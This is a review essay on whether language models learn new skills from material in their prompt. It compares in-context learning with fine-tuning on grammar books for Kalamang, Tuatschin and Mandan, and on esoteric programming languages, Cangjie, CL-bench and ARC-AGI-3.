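In *Learning to Learn from Context*, Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) provide broader evidence from outside translation. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, to answer questions about supplied documents. They used a model to change the names, numbers and order in 3,515 public documents, including court opinions and technical standards, so that answers from memory would be wrong. On one well-known standard, a model that had answered every question from memory scored almost zero after the rewrite. They kept only questions that a larger model could answer much better with the document than without it. They then trained the smaller model on about 9,600 of the larger model's answers, including the reasoning.

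They tested it on *CL-bench*, where an answer counts only if it meets every one of a list of criteria. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| Training | All tasks | Public documents | Fictional or unclear documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.7 | 9.0 | 17.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.8 | 12.2 | 31.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 24.6 | 14.1 | 32.9 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 16.9 | – | – |

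The largest gain was on fictional material, which the model couldn't have known beforehand. Its score on SimpleQA, a test of remembered facts, fell slightly after fine-tuning, from 20.9 to 18.7. Both results are consistent with the model getting better at using a document without gaining stored knowledge. But the training questions followed *CL-bench*'s categories, so the model also had practice in that style of test. It improved from 88.4% to 92.5% on a mathematics contest that involves no document, so some of the benefit probably came from better general reasoning, learned from the larger model.

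Here supervised fine-tuning worked much better than reinforcement learning alone, the opposite of the result on unseen languages. The most likely reason is that Wu's team fine-tuned on worked reasoning, while Šnajdr's fine-tuned on translations alone. *Context-CoT* (2026) supports this explanation. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on reasoning grounded in documents raised its *CL-bench* score from 9.1% to 12.9%, while fine-tuning on answers alone barely helped. Reinforcement learning may therefore be unnecessary if training gives the model practice in using information in the prompt.

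Games provide evidence about learning from experience in the context. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, trained models on five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack. The model played each game three times with a record of its earlier attempts in the context. The reward counted its successes over all three attempts, so the model could benefit from using an early one to gather information. On Maze and Mastermind, two games it had not been trained on, the trained Qwen3-14B matched OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.2. Maze is the clearer case of transfer, because Mastermind is quite like Wordle, where the player also works out a hidden sequence from feedback.

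### One skill or several?

All these studies support the claim that training can teach a model to use its context, but it is harder to justify calling that ability "general". Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined this in *From Copying to Composition*, using made-up word endings. One prompt defines *-or* as "big", *-il* as "small", *-um* as "one" and *-nak* as "many". It includes examples of three of the four combinations, such as *zud-or-um* for one big *zud*, and the model must write the word for many big *wugs*. A model that applies the definitions writes *wug-or-nak*, while one that copies the nearest example writes *wug-or-um*. The endings and their meanings change in every prompt, so the model can't answer from memory.

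Of 17 models, eight clearly preferred the correct form, six preferred the copy and three were in between. Size didn't determine the result, since Qwen3-1.7B got the form right and the much larger Pythia-12B copied. The team also tested versions of one model, OLMo-2-7B, saved at different points in pretraining. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested meaning ("many") began to influence the answer more than the ending in the nearest example did. The model chose correctly among four options more often than chance only after about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it wrote the form unaided after about 3.6 trillion. Ordinary pretraining can therefore produce this ability without being designed to, but the ability develops late and in stages. Eleven of 16 other training runs never clearly produced it.

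Yang's team then tried to teach the ability to SmolLM2-1.7B, a small model that copied. Training it on more ordinary text containing definitions made no difference. When artificial documents that define endings and then use them made up 3% of the training text, the model soon stopped copying and eventually wrote nearly every form correctly. In a separate run, training on exercises in which a label's definition is followed by a question about it raised the model's accuracy by 17.6 points on a question-sorting test with made-up labels, but did not help with the endings. Similarly, larger models trained on the endings didn't reliably improve on other tests that require combining rules. The models had learned particular ways of using a prompt, and they mostly improved only at the ones they had practised.

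Even the choice of examples in a training prompt matters. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studied this in four models on translation and on converting questions into code. It found that models trained with randomly chosen examples gained little from a close match in a test prompt. Models trained with similar examples were more likely to copy, and did worse when there was no close match. Mixing similar and dissimilar examples avoided both problems. Šnajdr's program always chose similar sentences, which may have encouraged copying.

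More varied practice can produce a broader skill, at least in small transformers trained on artificial tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained such models on linear functions, as Garg's team had done. Models trained on too narrow a range of functions could learn new ones only within that range, but past a certain level of diversity they could learn functions from the whole space. This suggests that Yang's narrow results may partly reflect a narrow range of training tasks. Leading models are trained on far more kinds of document, so their skill may be broader, but outsiders can't inspect the training to find out.

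### New content, practised operations

Šnajdr and colleagues write that reinforcement learning "elicits" the skill, a word that suggests the ability was there already. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what reinforcement learning does depends on the model's state beforehand. If the model occasionally produces a complete correct solution, reinforcement learning mainly makes that solution more frequent. If the model can do each step but never combines them, reinforcement learning may teach it to, though in Qu's experiments this could fail when the model never came upon a full solution that could be rewarded. If the model can't do some of the steps, it first needs other training to learn them.

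There is also evidence that reinforcement learning can build new skills as well as amplify existing ones. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), models practised using memory and using context separately, then learned to combine the two through reinforcement learning. Without that last step, the models couldn't match the results even with many attempts at each question. But when a model had already practised the combination, 32 attempts were enough for it to match the version trained by reinforcement learning.

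The untrained Qwen3-4B could already use the Kalamang material a little, and chrF gives credit for partly correct translations, so training seems mostly to have amplified an ability the model already had. One could test this by having the untrained model translate each sentence a hundred times and checking whether its best attempts match the trained model's usual ones, but the paper reports no such comparison.

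A model can learn content from a book that was not in its training. For example, it could use a word list for a language invented after its release. The operations it applies to the list still come from training, and more practice improves them. A book that teaches a new procedure made of familiar steps could take a model further beyond its training, but GPT-4o-mini mostly failed at new combinations of rules in the enciphered languages until it had practised them. Larger models may need less of this practice. How much a model can gain from a book after release therefore depends on its earlier training as well as on the book.

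## Does reading the book in context work as well as training on it?

A developer can put a book in a model's prompt or train the model on it. The model keeps what it gains from training, but text in the prompt helps only while it is there. If training on the same book always worked as well, reading it in context would just be a quicker way to get a skill that training could also produce. Experiments on Kalamang and other languages have compared the two methods, with mixed results.

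### What each method costs

As a model reads a prompt, it stores a set of numbers for every token and uses them while writing its answer. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the text. According to Eyuboglu and colleagues, a Llama model with 70 billion weights needs 84 gigabytes of memory to answer one question about a 128,000-token text. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights running on one processor, raising the context from 1,000 to 120,000 tokens cuts the maximum output per second by a factor of 77.

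Fine-tuning, by contrast, takes a lot of compute up front, but afterwards the prompt needs only the sentence to translate. Someone with a few sentences to translate will therefore prefer to put the book in the prompt, while a service that uses the same book all day may prefer training.

### Using a fact in a new form

The methods also differ in how well a model can combine the new material with what it already knows. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), researchers trained a small GPT-3 model on statements that described an invented person and then gave the name. The model produced the name from the description 99.9% of the time, but never the description from the name. When the prompt contained such a statement, a GPT-3 model of the same size reversed it 97% of the time. The test in context was much easier, however, because the prompt contained the one statement the model needed, along with three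 solved examples.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) made the comparison fairer by putting a whole set of invented facts in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Flash still reversed nearly all the facts about fictional celebrities when they were in context, and almost none after fine-tuning. The gap was smaller for statements with nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". On a larger set of facts about 110 invented categories, the model was better at reversing facts and combining two of them when it had the facts in context than after fine-tuning. Context barely helped with categories for which the material gave only one fact.

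The researchers then had a model read the documents in context and write rephrasings, reversals and inferences. When they added these to the training data, the fine-tuned model did much better and often beat the model that had the documents in context. Fine-tuning on the plain documents had therefore stored the facts, but not in a form the model could use flexibly.

This could matter for translation, because a model trained only to turn Kalamang into English might be poor at producing Kalamang, even if it had learned the words. A model with the word list in its prompt can look up words in either direction.

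### Three grammar books

In July 2026, Ravikumar and colleagues compared context and fine-tuning on grammars of Kalamang, Tuatschin and Mandan. Mandan is a critically endangered language of the United States that often packs into one word what English spreads over several. The researchers wanted to turn a grammar book into training data automatically:

1. A small language model, trained on about 200 hand-labelled lines per language, found the example sentences, glosses and translations in the book.
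2. Gemini 2.5 Flash turned the explanations into short rules, such as "add this ending to an object". It produced 399 rules for Kalamang, 144 for Tuatschin and 519 for Mandan.
3. A program took 400 real sentences and chose a word in each to replace with others from the dictionary. Gemini wrote the new sentences, using the rules to get the endings right. "They hugged the scared woman" became "They hugged the slow woman", for instance, in both Kalamang and English.
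4. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the results and tested it on 500 other sentences from the book.

They varied the kind of word replaced, the number of new sentences and whether Gemini received the short rules or the full sections of the book. This gave 32 fine-tuned models per language, each trained on between about 1,900 and 7,660 synthetic sentences. For comparison, they fine-tuned Gemini on the 750 to 900 real sentences from each book, and also tested it with grammar and dictionary entries in its prompt. The table shows chrF++ scores for translation into English:

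| Method | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short rules in context | 25.3 | 21.5 | 9.8 |
| Grammar sections in context | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuning on real sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic sentences, average | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |
| Fine-tuning on synthetic sentences, best of 32 | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |

Reading the book in context worked best for Kalamang by a wide margin, and fine-tuning worked best for the other two languages. The best scores from synthetic data are inflated, though, because the researchers picked them from 32 attempts using the test results. Some of the training was also unstable. In one series of Kalamang models, the score fell from 17.0 to 8.3 when the number of new sentences per original increased from 10 to 15, then rose to 18.3 at 20, even though each larger set contained the smaller ones.

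Comparing all 32 models trained on synthetic data for each language is more reliable than comparing only the best one. None of the Kalamang models did better than a model given the grammar sections in context, but 24 of the Tuatschin models and 14 of the Mandan models did. This is fairly solid evidence that context works better for Kalamang and training works better for Tuatschin. For Mandan, most of the models trained on synthetic data did worse than context, and 27 of the 32 did worse than the model trained on real sentences.

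### Why the order changes

Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar in context helps most when a model has no prior knowledge of the language. This fits Kalamang, where Gemini scored 11.3 without help, and the Romansh dialect Tuatschin, where it scored 22.3 because it had probably trained on related varieties. But it doesn't fit Mandan, where Gemini scored only 10.5 without help and the grammar sections added less than a point. The researchers also suggest that context may help adapt a model to a particular dialect, but it added little for Tuatschin.

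The dictionaries are a better explanation. The prompts with grammar also included dictionary entries for words in the sentence, which the fine-tuned models did not receive when translating. The Kalamang dictionary had 2,558 entries, while the Mandan one had only 459. Mandan words are also long and built from many parts, which makes them harder to look up. The fine-tuned Kalamang models often repeated a familiar word or made something up when a sentence contained a word they hadn't learned. Since vocabulary also accounts for much of the gain in other Kalamang experiments, a good dictionary in the prompt could explain most of context's lead for Kalamang.

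The researchers also fine-tuned Gemini lightly, training only a very small set of added weights in three passes through the data, to stop it from memorising the sentences. The small translation model that Aycock and colleagues fine-tuned on sentence pairs from the same Kalamang book scored 28.6, although on different test sentences. Gemini's 12.7 therefore probably reflects this way of training more than how much a model could learn from the sentences.

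For Tuatschin, a few hundred sentences may have been enough because Gemini already understood much of the language. To find out whether prior knowledge or the dictionary matters more, the researchers could give the fine-tuned models the same dictionary entries in their prompts. If the Kalamang gap then disappeared, that would mean it came from vocabulary rather than from the difference between learning in context and fine-tuning.

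### Compressing the book into a cartridge

Another approach starts with a model that can use the book in context and trains a replacement for the text. Eyuboglu and colleagues keep the model's weights fixed and train a small KV cache, which they call a cartridge. An ordinary cache holds numbers computed from every token of the book, while a cartridge has room for perhaps a few thousand tokens. Training adjusts the cartridge's numbers until the model responds as it would with the book in context.

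The obvious way to train a cartridge is to have the model predict the text of the book. In a test on a company's annual report, this produced near-perfect recall of the text in 107 times less memory, but the model did badly on other kinds of question about it. The researchers therefore developed a method called self-study:

1. A program takes a random passage of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the book.
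2. With the passage in context, the model writes a question or request about it. One of five types of general instruction guides the model, such as to ask for a summary or think of a practical use.
3. The model answers, still with the passage in context.
4. The program removes the passage, loads the cartridge and adjusts it so that the model gives the same probabilities for each next token as it did with the passage.

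The last step is called context distillation. At each token it reduces

D( p(next token | passage, text so far) ‖ p(next token | cartridge, text so far) ),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The model is therefore its own teacher, and the cartridge learns to reproduce what the passage made it do.

For Kalamang, the researchers used a Llama model with eight billion weights and the 484,000-token version of Visser's grammar, which is nearly four times as long as the model's context. With the cartridge, the model scored as well at translating into English as it did with the short extract that Tanzer's team chose by hand. It scored 11.0 chrF points higher than it did with the first 130,000 tokens of the book in its prompt, but that is a weak baseline because it leaves out the word list at the end of the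 book.

Both parts of the method improved the results. In smaller trials on the Kalamang material, using five types of instruction instead of one raised chrF from 24.1 to 32.0. Matching the probabilities, rather than just training on the written answers, added about eight points.

Across the study's three main tests, cartridges matched ordinary prompting with 38.6 times less memory on average. Making one took about half an hour on eight high-end processors, which is far more computation than reading the book once takes. When the researchers loaded cartridges for two companies' annual reports together, the model could answer questions that needed both reports, without further training.

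A cartridge is something between context and weights, because it can be saved and reused, but the model loses the ability when the cartridge is removed. When the researchers instead trained added weights of about the same size, the Kalamang score was 4.5 points lower. Leaving the weights alone also protects the model's other skills. With the largest set of added weights, the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell to 45.3%, compared with 54.3% for a cartridge of similar size.

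### Training the book into the weights

SIEVE, the method that Asawa and colleagues published in April 2026, also uses context distillation but changes the model's own weights. It relies on the fact that only a small part of a long text applies to any one question:

1. A model splits the text into self-contained pieces, such as single grammar rules.
2. A second model, which has had only pretraining, picks a few pieces that go together. The researchers found that models with further training kept picking the same ones.
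3. The first model writes a question that those pieces would help to answer, using three real questions as a guide to the format.
4. The model checks every piece to see whether it applies to the question. The researchers skipped this step for Kalamang, because a model that doesn't know the language can write questions only from the pieces it has been given.
5. The model answers with only the relevant pieces in context, and training adjusts its weights so that it gives similar probabilities without them.

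The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on translation into English, using a Kalamang extract of about 50,000 tokens. The model scored 15.9 chrF with no material, 19.1 with a cartridge and 24.5 after SIEVE. The cartridge and SIEVE methods each used 16,000 synthetic examples. The cartridge result is weaker evidence than the others because a rival team produced it, with a different model and a shorter text than Eyuboglu's team used.

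On Kalamang, training with SIEVE at best matched putting the extract in the prompt. The paper describes the scores as equal in one passage, but describes SIEVE as falling short in another.

SIEVE did beat prompting on a task where the model had to price a basket of goods using 30 shop discount rules. Its accuracy was 37.7% higher, in relative terms, than that of the same model with all the rules in its prompt. An important reason is that SIEVE trained the model on answers written with only the relevant rules in context, which is easier than working from the full list. With 8,000 synthetic questions, the model got 36% of prices right when trained this way, and 30% when the training answers were written with all the rules in context.

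The method still depends on the model being able to use the material in context. If a model can't apply a rule that is in its prompt, its own answers are poor training data. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, got only 4.5% of prices right with the rules in its prompt and 3.4% after SIEVE.

### A language without meanings

Ghosh, Das and colleagues avoided the problem of prior knowledge in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (April 2026) by using formal languages. These are sets of strings, such as sequences of digits, that follow invented rules and have no meaning. One rule, for example, replaces a symbol with "3 1" half the time and "1 2 3" the other half. Other rules combine such pieces into longer and longer sequences.

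The researchers tested 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion weights. Each model received the same strings either as training data or in its prompt, with no instructions or explanation of the rules. The researchers used the best of up to 50 passes through the data for fine-tuning, and the best number of repetitions of the examples for learning in context.

The researchers measured learning by checking whether a model gave a higher probability to correct strings than to strings with a single mistake. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct string ranks above a randomly chosen incorrect one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

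With enough training strings (512, for example), every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in context, average scores by model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama 3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Part of this gap arises because the fine-tuned models had many more examples. With equal numbers of examples, fine-tuning still did better in most models, and its lead grew as the number increased. Learning in context came close to fine-tuning in three of the models with about seven billion weights, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama 2 families.

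The fine-tuned models had learned the original language better, but their advantage disappeared when the researchers then changed between one and five of its rules and tested the models on the new versions. Fine-tuning and reading the book in context worked about equally well on these versions, and both worked well only when one rule had changed.

In-context learning was also more sensitive than fine-tuning to the choice of symbols. When the researchers replaced the digits with tokens that models had rarely processed in pretraining, Qwen-2.5-7B did worst in context, while fine-tuning still worked well. In-context learning therefore depends on how well pretraining prepared the model for the symbols, even when the rules are the same. This could slightly hold back a model reading a language with unusual spelling.

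The experiment tests learning from examples alone, so it can't show whether training or context is better for learning from a grammar's explanations. The strings also have no vocabulary to look up. The models were small by current standards and had not been trained to follow instructions. Larger models may learn better in context, though Ghosh and colleagues expect fine-tuning to still work better.

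### Can context teach what training cannot?

None of these studies shows a model learning a skill from context that it could not learn by training on the same material. Where context had an advantage, better training usually reduced or removed it. Lampinen's team closed the gap on invented facts by adding worked inferences to the training data. In the cartridge and SIEVE studies, training brought Kalamang translation at least close to the quality of ordinary prompting. Context kept a large advantage only in Ravikumar's Kalamang test, where the fine-tuned models had no dictionary when translating.

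Lampinen and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on a procedure rather than facts. Gemini had to apply invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, including in combinations that the examples didn't contain. Putting the examples in context again worked better than plain fine-tuning, especially when there were few of them, and adding worked inferences to the training data improved the fine-tuned model. This task resembles learning grammar more than reversing a fact does, and the results give no sign that training can't teach procedures.

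But successful training often used data that a model generated with the text in its prompt, such as Lampinen's extra data, the cartridge conversations and SIEVE's answers. A model can therefore show a skill in context before anyone has prepared the training that would make it permanent. Plain training on a book's text may fail to teach that skill, even if the model can then recite the book.

*When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why neither method is always better. If a text fits in the context and the model retains it, fine-tuning can add at most the useful information that the model fails to extract from the prompt. But if a model has too few trainable weights to store what the context provides, fine-tuning cannot match reading the text in context, however much data the model trains on. Storage is unlikely to be the problem for Kalamang, since even a small model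 can store far more than the word list.

On this account, fine-tuning helps most when a model uses its prompt badly. Many of the models in the grammar experiments did, often failing to find the right rule in a long list. SIEVE's success with the discount rules also fits, since its training answers came from prompts in which someone had already picked out the relevant rules. If a model made full use of a grammar book in its context, training on the same book would add little except permanence and lower running costs.

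## Can models pick up other unfamiliar skills from context?

Translation is a lenient test because chrF gives partial credit, whereas a program with one wrong symbol often won't run. Researchers have also tested learning from context with rare programming languages, documents full of invented rules, and games without instructions. These tasks differ from the grammar-book experiments in what the model is given and what it has to work out.

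| Task | What the model receives | What it must work out | What it can probably do already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating with a grammar book | Word list, explanations, translated examples | Which words and rules apply to a sentence | Translate between other languages |
| Programming in a rare language | Documentation, sometimes a way to run programs | How to express a method in the new language | Solve the same problem in Python |
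| Using an invented document | The complete rules or data | Which parts apply and what follows from them | Reason about real laws, manuals and data |
| Playing an unexplained game | A grid of coloured cells and a few controls | The rules and the goal | Plan, search and keep track of positions |

### Programming from a manual

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) tested models on five programming languages whose designers made them awkward on purpose. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which change numbers on a memory tape. Befunge-98 programs run in different directions across a grid, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. Whitespace ignores everything except spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like dialogue from a play. All five can express any computation that Python can, but programmers rarely use them.

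*EsoLang-Bench* has 80 programming problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. A program must produce exactly the right output on six hidden test cases. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. When the prompt included the full documentation for an esoteric language, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in that language, and every problem that any model solved came from the easiest quarter. Including three solved examples in the prompt raised the average by 0.8 points, which could be chance. *EsoLang-Bench* concludes in its workshop abstract that examples in a prompt mainly activate what a model learned in training.

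The kind of error depended on the language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 usually wrote valid code that did the wrong thing, for example by moving one memory cell too far. It often had the right general approach but translated it badly into the available commands. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70 to 100% of its programs failed before they started running because it broke basic syntax rules, such as Shakespeare's rule that a character must be introduced before being given lines.

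Three months later, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, gave GPT-5.4 a proper workspace. It could edit files, run programs as often as it liked, and submit up to three answers per problem. These are the percentages of problems it solved under each set of conditions:

| Language | Projects on GitHub | Documentation only | Up to five rounds of error messages | Full workspace |
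|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5 | 6.2 | 98.8 |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 100 |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0 | 1.2 | – |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 100 |

GPT-5.4 solved every problem in the second experiment, so it could evidently learn enough Whitespace while working, once it could test its programs freely. Sharma and Chopra had attributed its earlier score of zero on Whitespace to a lack of training data, but the language was just as rare in the second experiment. Other models did less well in the same workspace. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 86.9% over the four languages, and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3%.

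In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest models often wrote a Python program to generate the code instead of writing it directly, and corrected the Python when the result failed. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck by hand, which failed, and then wrote a generator whose 24,500-byte output passed. When the researchers banned such generators, GPT-5.4 solved 29 of the 80 Brainfuck problems instead of 79, and Opus 4.6 solved 27 instead of 64. Generators in JavaScript or Rust worked nearly as well as Python ones. Most of the success in Brainfuck was therefore recombination, since the models turned an unfamiliar task into one they had practised.

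Sharma and colleagues also tried to pass the strategy on to weaker models. Written advice to build a generator hardly helped. With a small library of working Python code, distilled from Opus 4.6's attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 64 Brainfuck problems instead of 12, and GPT-5.4 mini solved 53 instead of 5. This resembles the Kalamang finding that examples help more than explanations, but the library also handled parts of the task, such as printing decimal numbers. In that respect it was more like the ready-made sentence analyses that helped models translate Xibe and Chintang.

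### A language newer than most training data

The models probably knew some Brainfuck beforehand, and Sharma and Chopra put the documentation in every prompt, so we can't tell from their scores how much the documentation contributed. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares results with and without documentation. It tests models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei first released in June 2024, using 155 problems adapted from HumanEval, a well-known set of Python exercises. The models had probably seen the Python versions in training, so any difficulty should come from the language.

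The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the last column, the model had up to 15 turns to search the documentation, run its code and check it against some of the tests.

| Model | No help | One search of the documentation | Up to five searches | Searches and running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 63.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 46.5 | 52.9 | 73.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 59.4 | 65.8 | 81.9 |

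DeepSeek and Qwen could write almost no Cangjie without help, so nearly all of their success depended on the documentation and the feedback. Claude either knew some Cangjie already or guessed well from similar languages. For DeepSeek and Qwen, a single search produced more than half of the total gain. This part of the experiment is the most similar to reading a grammar book.

Most of the remaining failures were errors in syntax and data types. With documentation, between 86% and 95% of the programs that compiled (passed the language's automatic check for errors) also passed every test, so improving a model's results in Cangjie depended mostly on getting its programs to compile. When Shen and colleagues took away Qwen's ability to run code, its score fell from 73.6% to 53.6%, about the same as with searches alone.

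Cangjie is easier to learn than Brainfuck because it was built for ordinary use. A model that knows several mainstream programming languages has to learn different names and rules for mostly familiar constructions, much as a model that knows Turkish and Japanese has to learn Kalamang's object marker.

### Giving familiar symbols new meanings

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, used a control like the one proposed earlier for *=at*, where two versions of a grammar book would give the marker opposite meanings. They wrote exact rules for a small version of the language C, then changed them. In one version, "+" subtracts and "−" adds, "<" means "greater than", and "and" is swapped with "or". In another, letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script replace the usual symbols. The prompt contained the rules and a program, and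 the model had to predict the final values of the program's variables.

Under the swapped rules, + means subtract, so a line that sets *x* to 7 + 2 gives *x* the value 5. The arithmetic is easy, and the prompt states the rule. Under the normal rules, the best of 11 models got up to 90% of final values right. Accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed the rules or made the programs more complex. When models had to write out every step of a program's execution, the best scored 35%.

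The researchers conclude that models often follow the meanings they learned in training instead of the rules they are given. The swapped symbols are good evidence for this, but the ancient letters have no competing meaning to mislead a model. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026), a later study using the same two changes, reports especially poor results with both. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from looking up every symbol repeatedly over a long calculation. Rare letters also split into more tokens, which nearly doubled the length of the shorter programs. In the formal-language experiments, some models learned worse from unusual tokens.

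A person told that "+" now means "minus" would make mistakes too, especially over hundreds of steps. But a person can work slowly and check each line, and a model with a code interpreter could write a program to apply the swapped rules. The results show that a model can't be relied on to override a strong habit just because its prompt states a different rule. Kalamang rarely creates such conflicts, because its words and endings have no established meanings for the model to unlearn.

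### Invented laws and manuals

*CL-bench* covers far more kinds of material, including the laws of invented countries, the rules of new games and the results of experiments. The best model in early 2026 solved 23.7% of its tasks. Its 500 contexts average 10,400 tokens, about a tenth the length of Visser's grammar, and the longest have 65,000. Experts spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

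To keep models from relying on prior knowledge, the experts invented material, altered real facts such as scientific definitions, or used documents too new or specialised to be common in training data. *ContextGuard* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 0.9% of a sample of 1,000 tasks when it was not given their contexts. Niche documents could still cue some stored knowledge, but that can't explain success on tasks about invented material, such as the laws of a fictional country.

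In one task, the context was the documentation for an imaginary fleet of delivery drones. A user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind, and told the model to bypass the safety checks with a function that does not exist. Google's Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the function, but its alternative left out a required request for airspace and did not fill in the drone's number or destination. It met two of the four criteria and got no credit.

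This scoring may make models look worse at learning than they are. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and an answer has to meet all of them. If the criteria were independent, a model that met each one 92% of the time would solve only about 25% of tasks, close to GPT-5.1's score. Errors tend to cluster, so GPT-5.1's actual rate per criterion is probably lower than 92%.

Unfair grading criteria don't seem to be the main reason models fail. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced 95.5% of the specification items it examined to the task or its context, and found no basis there for only 0.4%. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 55% involved ignoring something in the context, 62% involved misusing it, and 35% involved breaking a formatting instruction, with some answers failing in more than one way. Answers get no partial credit, so a model that understands a fictional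 law but numbers its paragraphs wrongly still scores zero.

Scores depended more on the form of the task than on its subject. Each of the ten models solved over 29% of tasks that involved finding and applying the provisions of a regulation. Giving legal advice, which requires a model to weigh evidence and decide which facts matter, was much harder, and Qwen 3 Max scored more than 25 points lower on it. Most models solved less than 15% of tasks based on new mathematical systems.

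The researchers also conclude that models are worse at induction (finding a rule in data) than at applying a rule they have been given, but there is reason to doubt that induction itself is the obstacle. The category that requires induction had the lowest average score, at 11.8%, but its tasks on observational data and simulated environments account for the low average. On its experimental data tasks, GPT-5.1 scored 31.1%, well above its overall score, and Claude Opus 4.5 also beat its overall score. The category has the longest contexts, and every model whose results the researchers broke down by length did worse on longer inputs. Claude Opus 4.8 also earned a gold-medal score on new linguistics olympiad problems, which consist almost entirely of induction.

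Models do somewhat better if they first turn the document into notes. In *From Context to Skills* (2026), models practised on a context and wrote short guides to it, which they then used alongside the original. GPT-5.1's score rose from 21.1% to 25.8%, and GPT-4.1's from 11.1% to 16.5%. The guides added no new information, so the models had been failing to use some of what was already in the prompt. Repeated attempts help less. On *CL-bench Life* (2026), a companion test with everyday material such as four months of bank statements, they added little after the eighth.

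GPT-5.1 dates from 2025. Its successors are far stronger in most areas but won't necessarily score higher here, since GPT-5.2 solved only 18.1% of the original tasks. No comparable results seem to exist for the leading models of late 2026.

### Games without instructions

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is a test made up of small games, with no manual to explain what the controls do or how to win. Each game uses a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one that introduces the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has discovered so far.

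The designers took several steps to keep prior knowledge from helping. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and official scores come from games that developers can't inspect. The designers treat two games as too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions. They also run a million random moves in each game to check that nobody can pass the later levels by luck.

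The score compares how many actions a player needs with how many people needed, so exhaustive trial and error scores low. In March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup that month.

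Some of this rise came from letting models keep what they had worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after each move and, in long games, also dropped the oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history instead of cutting it, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced only a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

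The same change raised GPT-6 Astra's score in September. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where it could keep only the notes it chose to write, and 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning. Its score on the standard setup depended heavily on how much it reasoned, but with its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every reasoning setting. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' software, compared with 30.16% on the standard setup.

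Both scores in each comparison come from the same weights, so extra training can't explain these gains. The models were learning the rules during the game, and the standard setup made them lose much of what they had learned. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% two months later, although on a different set of games. Memory doesn't explain that difference between models; something in Astra's training made it much better at this test.

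### Better learning or practice on similar games?

Developers could have trained on games of the same kind. The ARC Prize Foundation believes they did this, deliberately or not, for its two earlier tests, in which a model infers how one coloured grid turns into another. The tests write colours as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the same code in its reasoning, referring to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", although the prompt had not mentioned the test's name or the colours. According to the foundation, a developer could train for the hidden tasks without access to them by having a model invent and solve similar ones, checking the answers and training on the successful reasoning.

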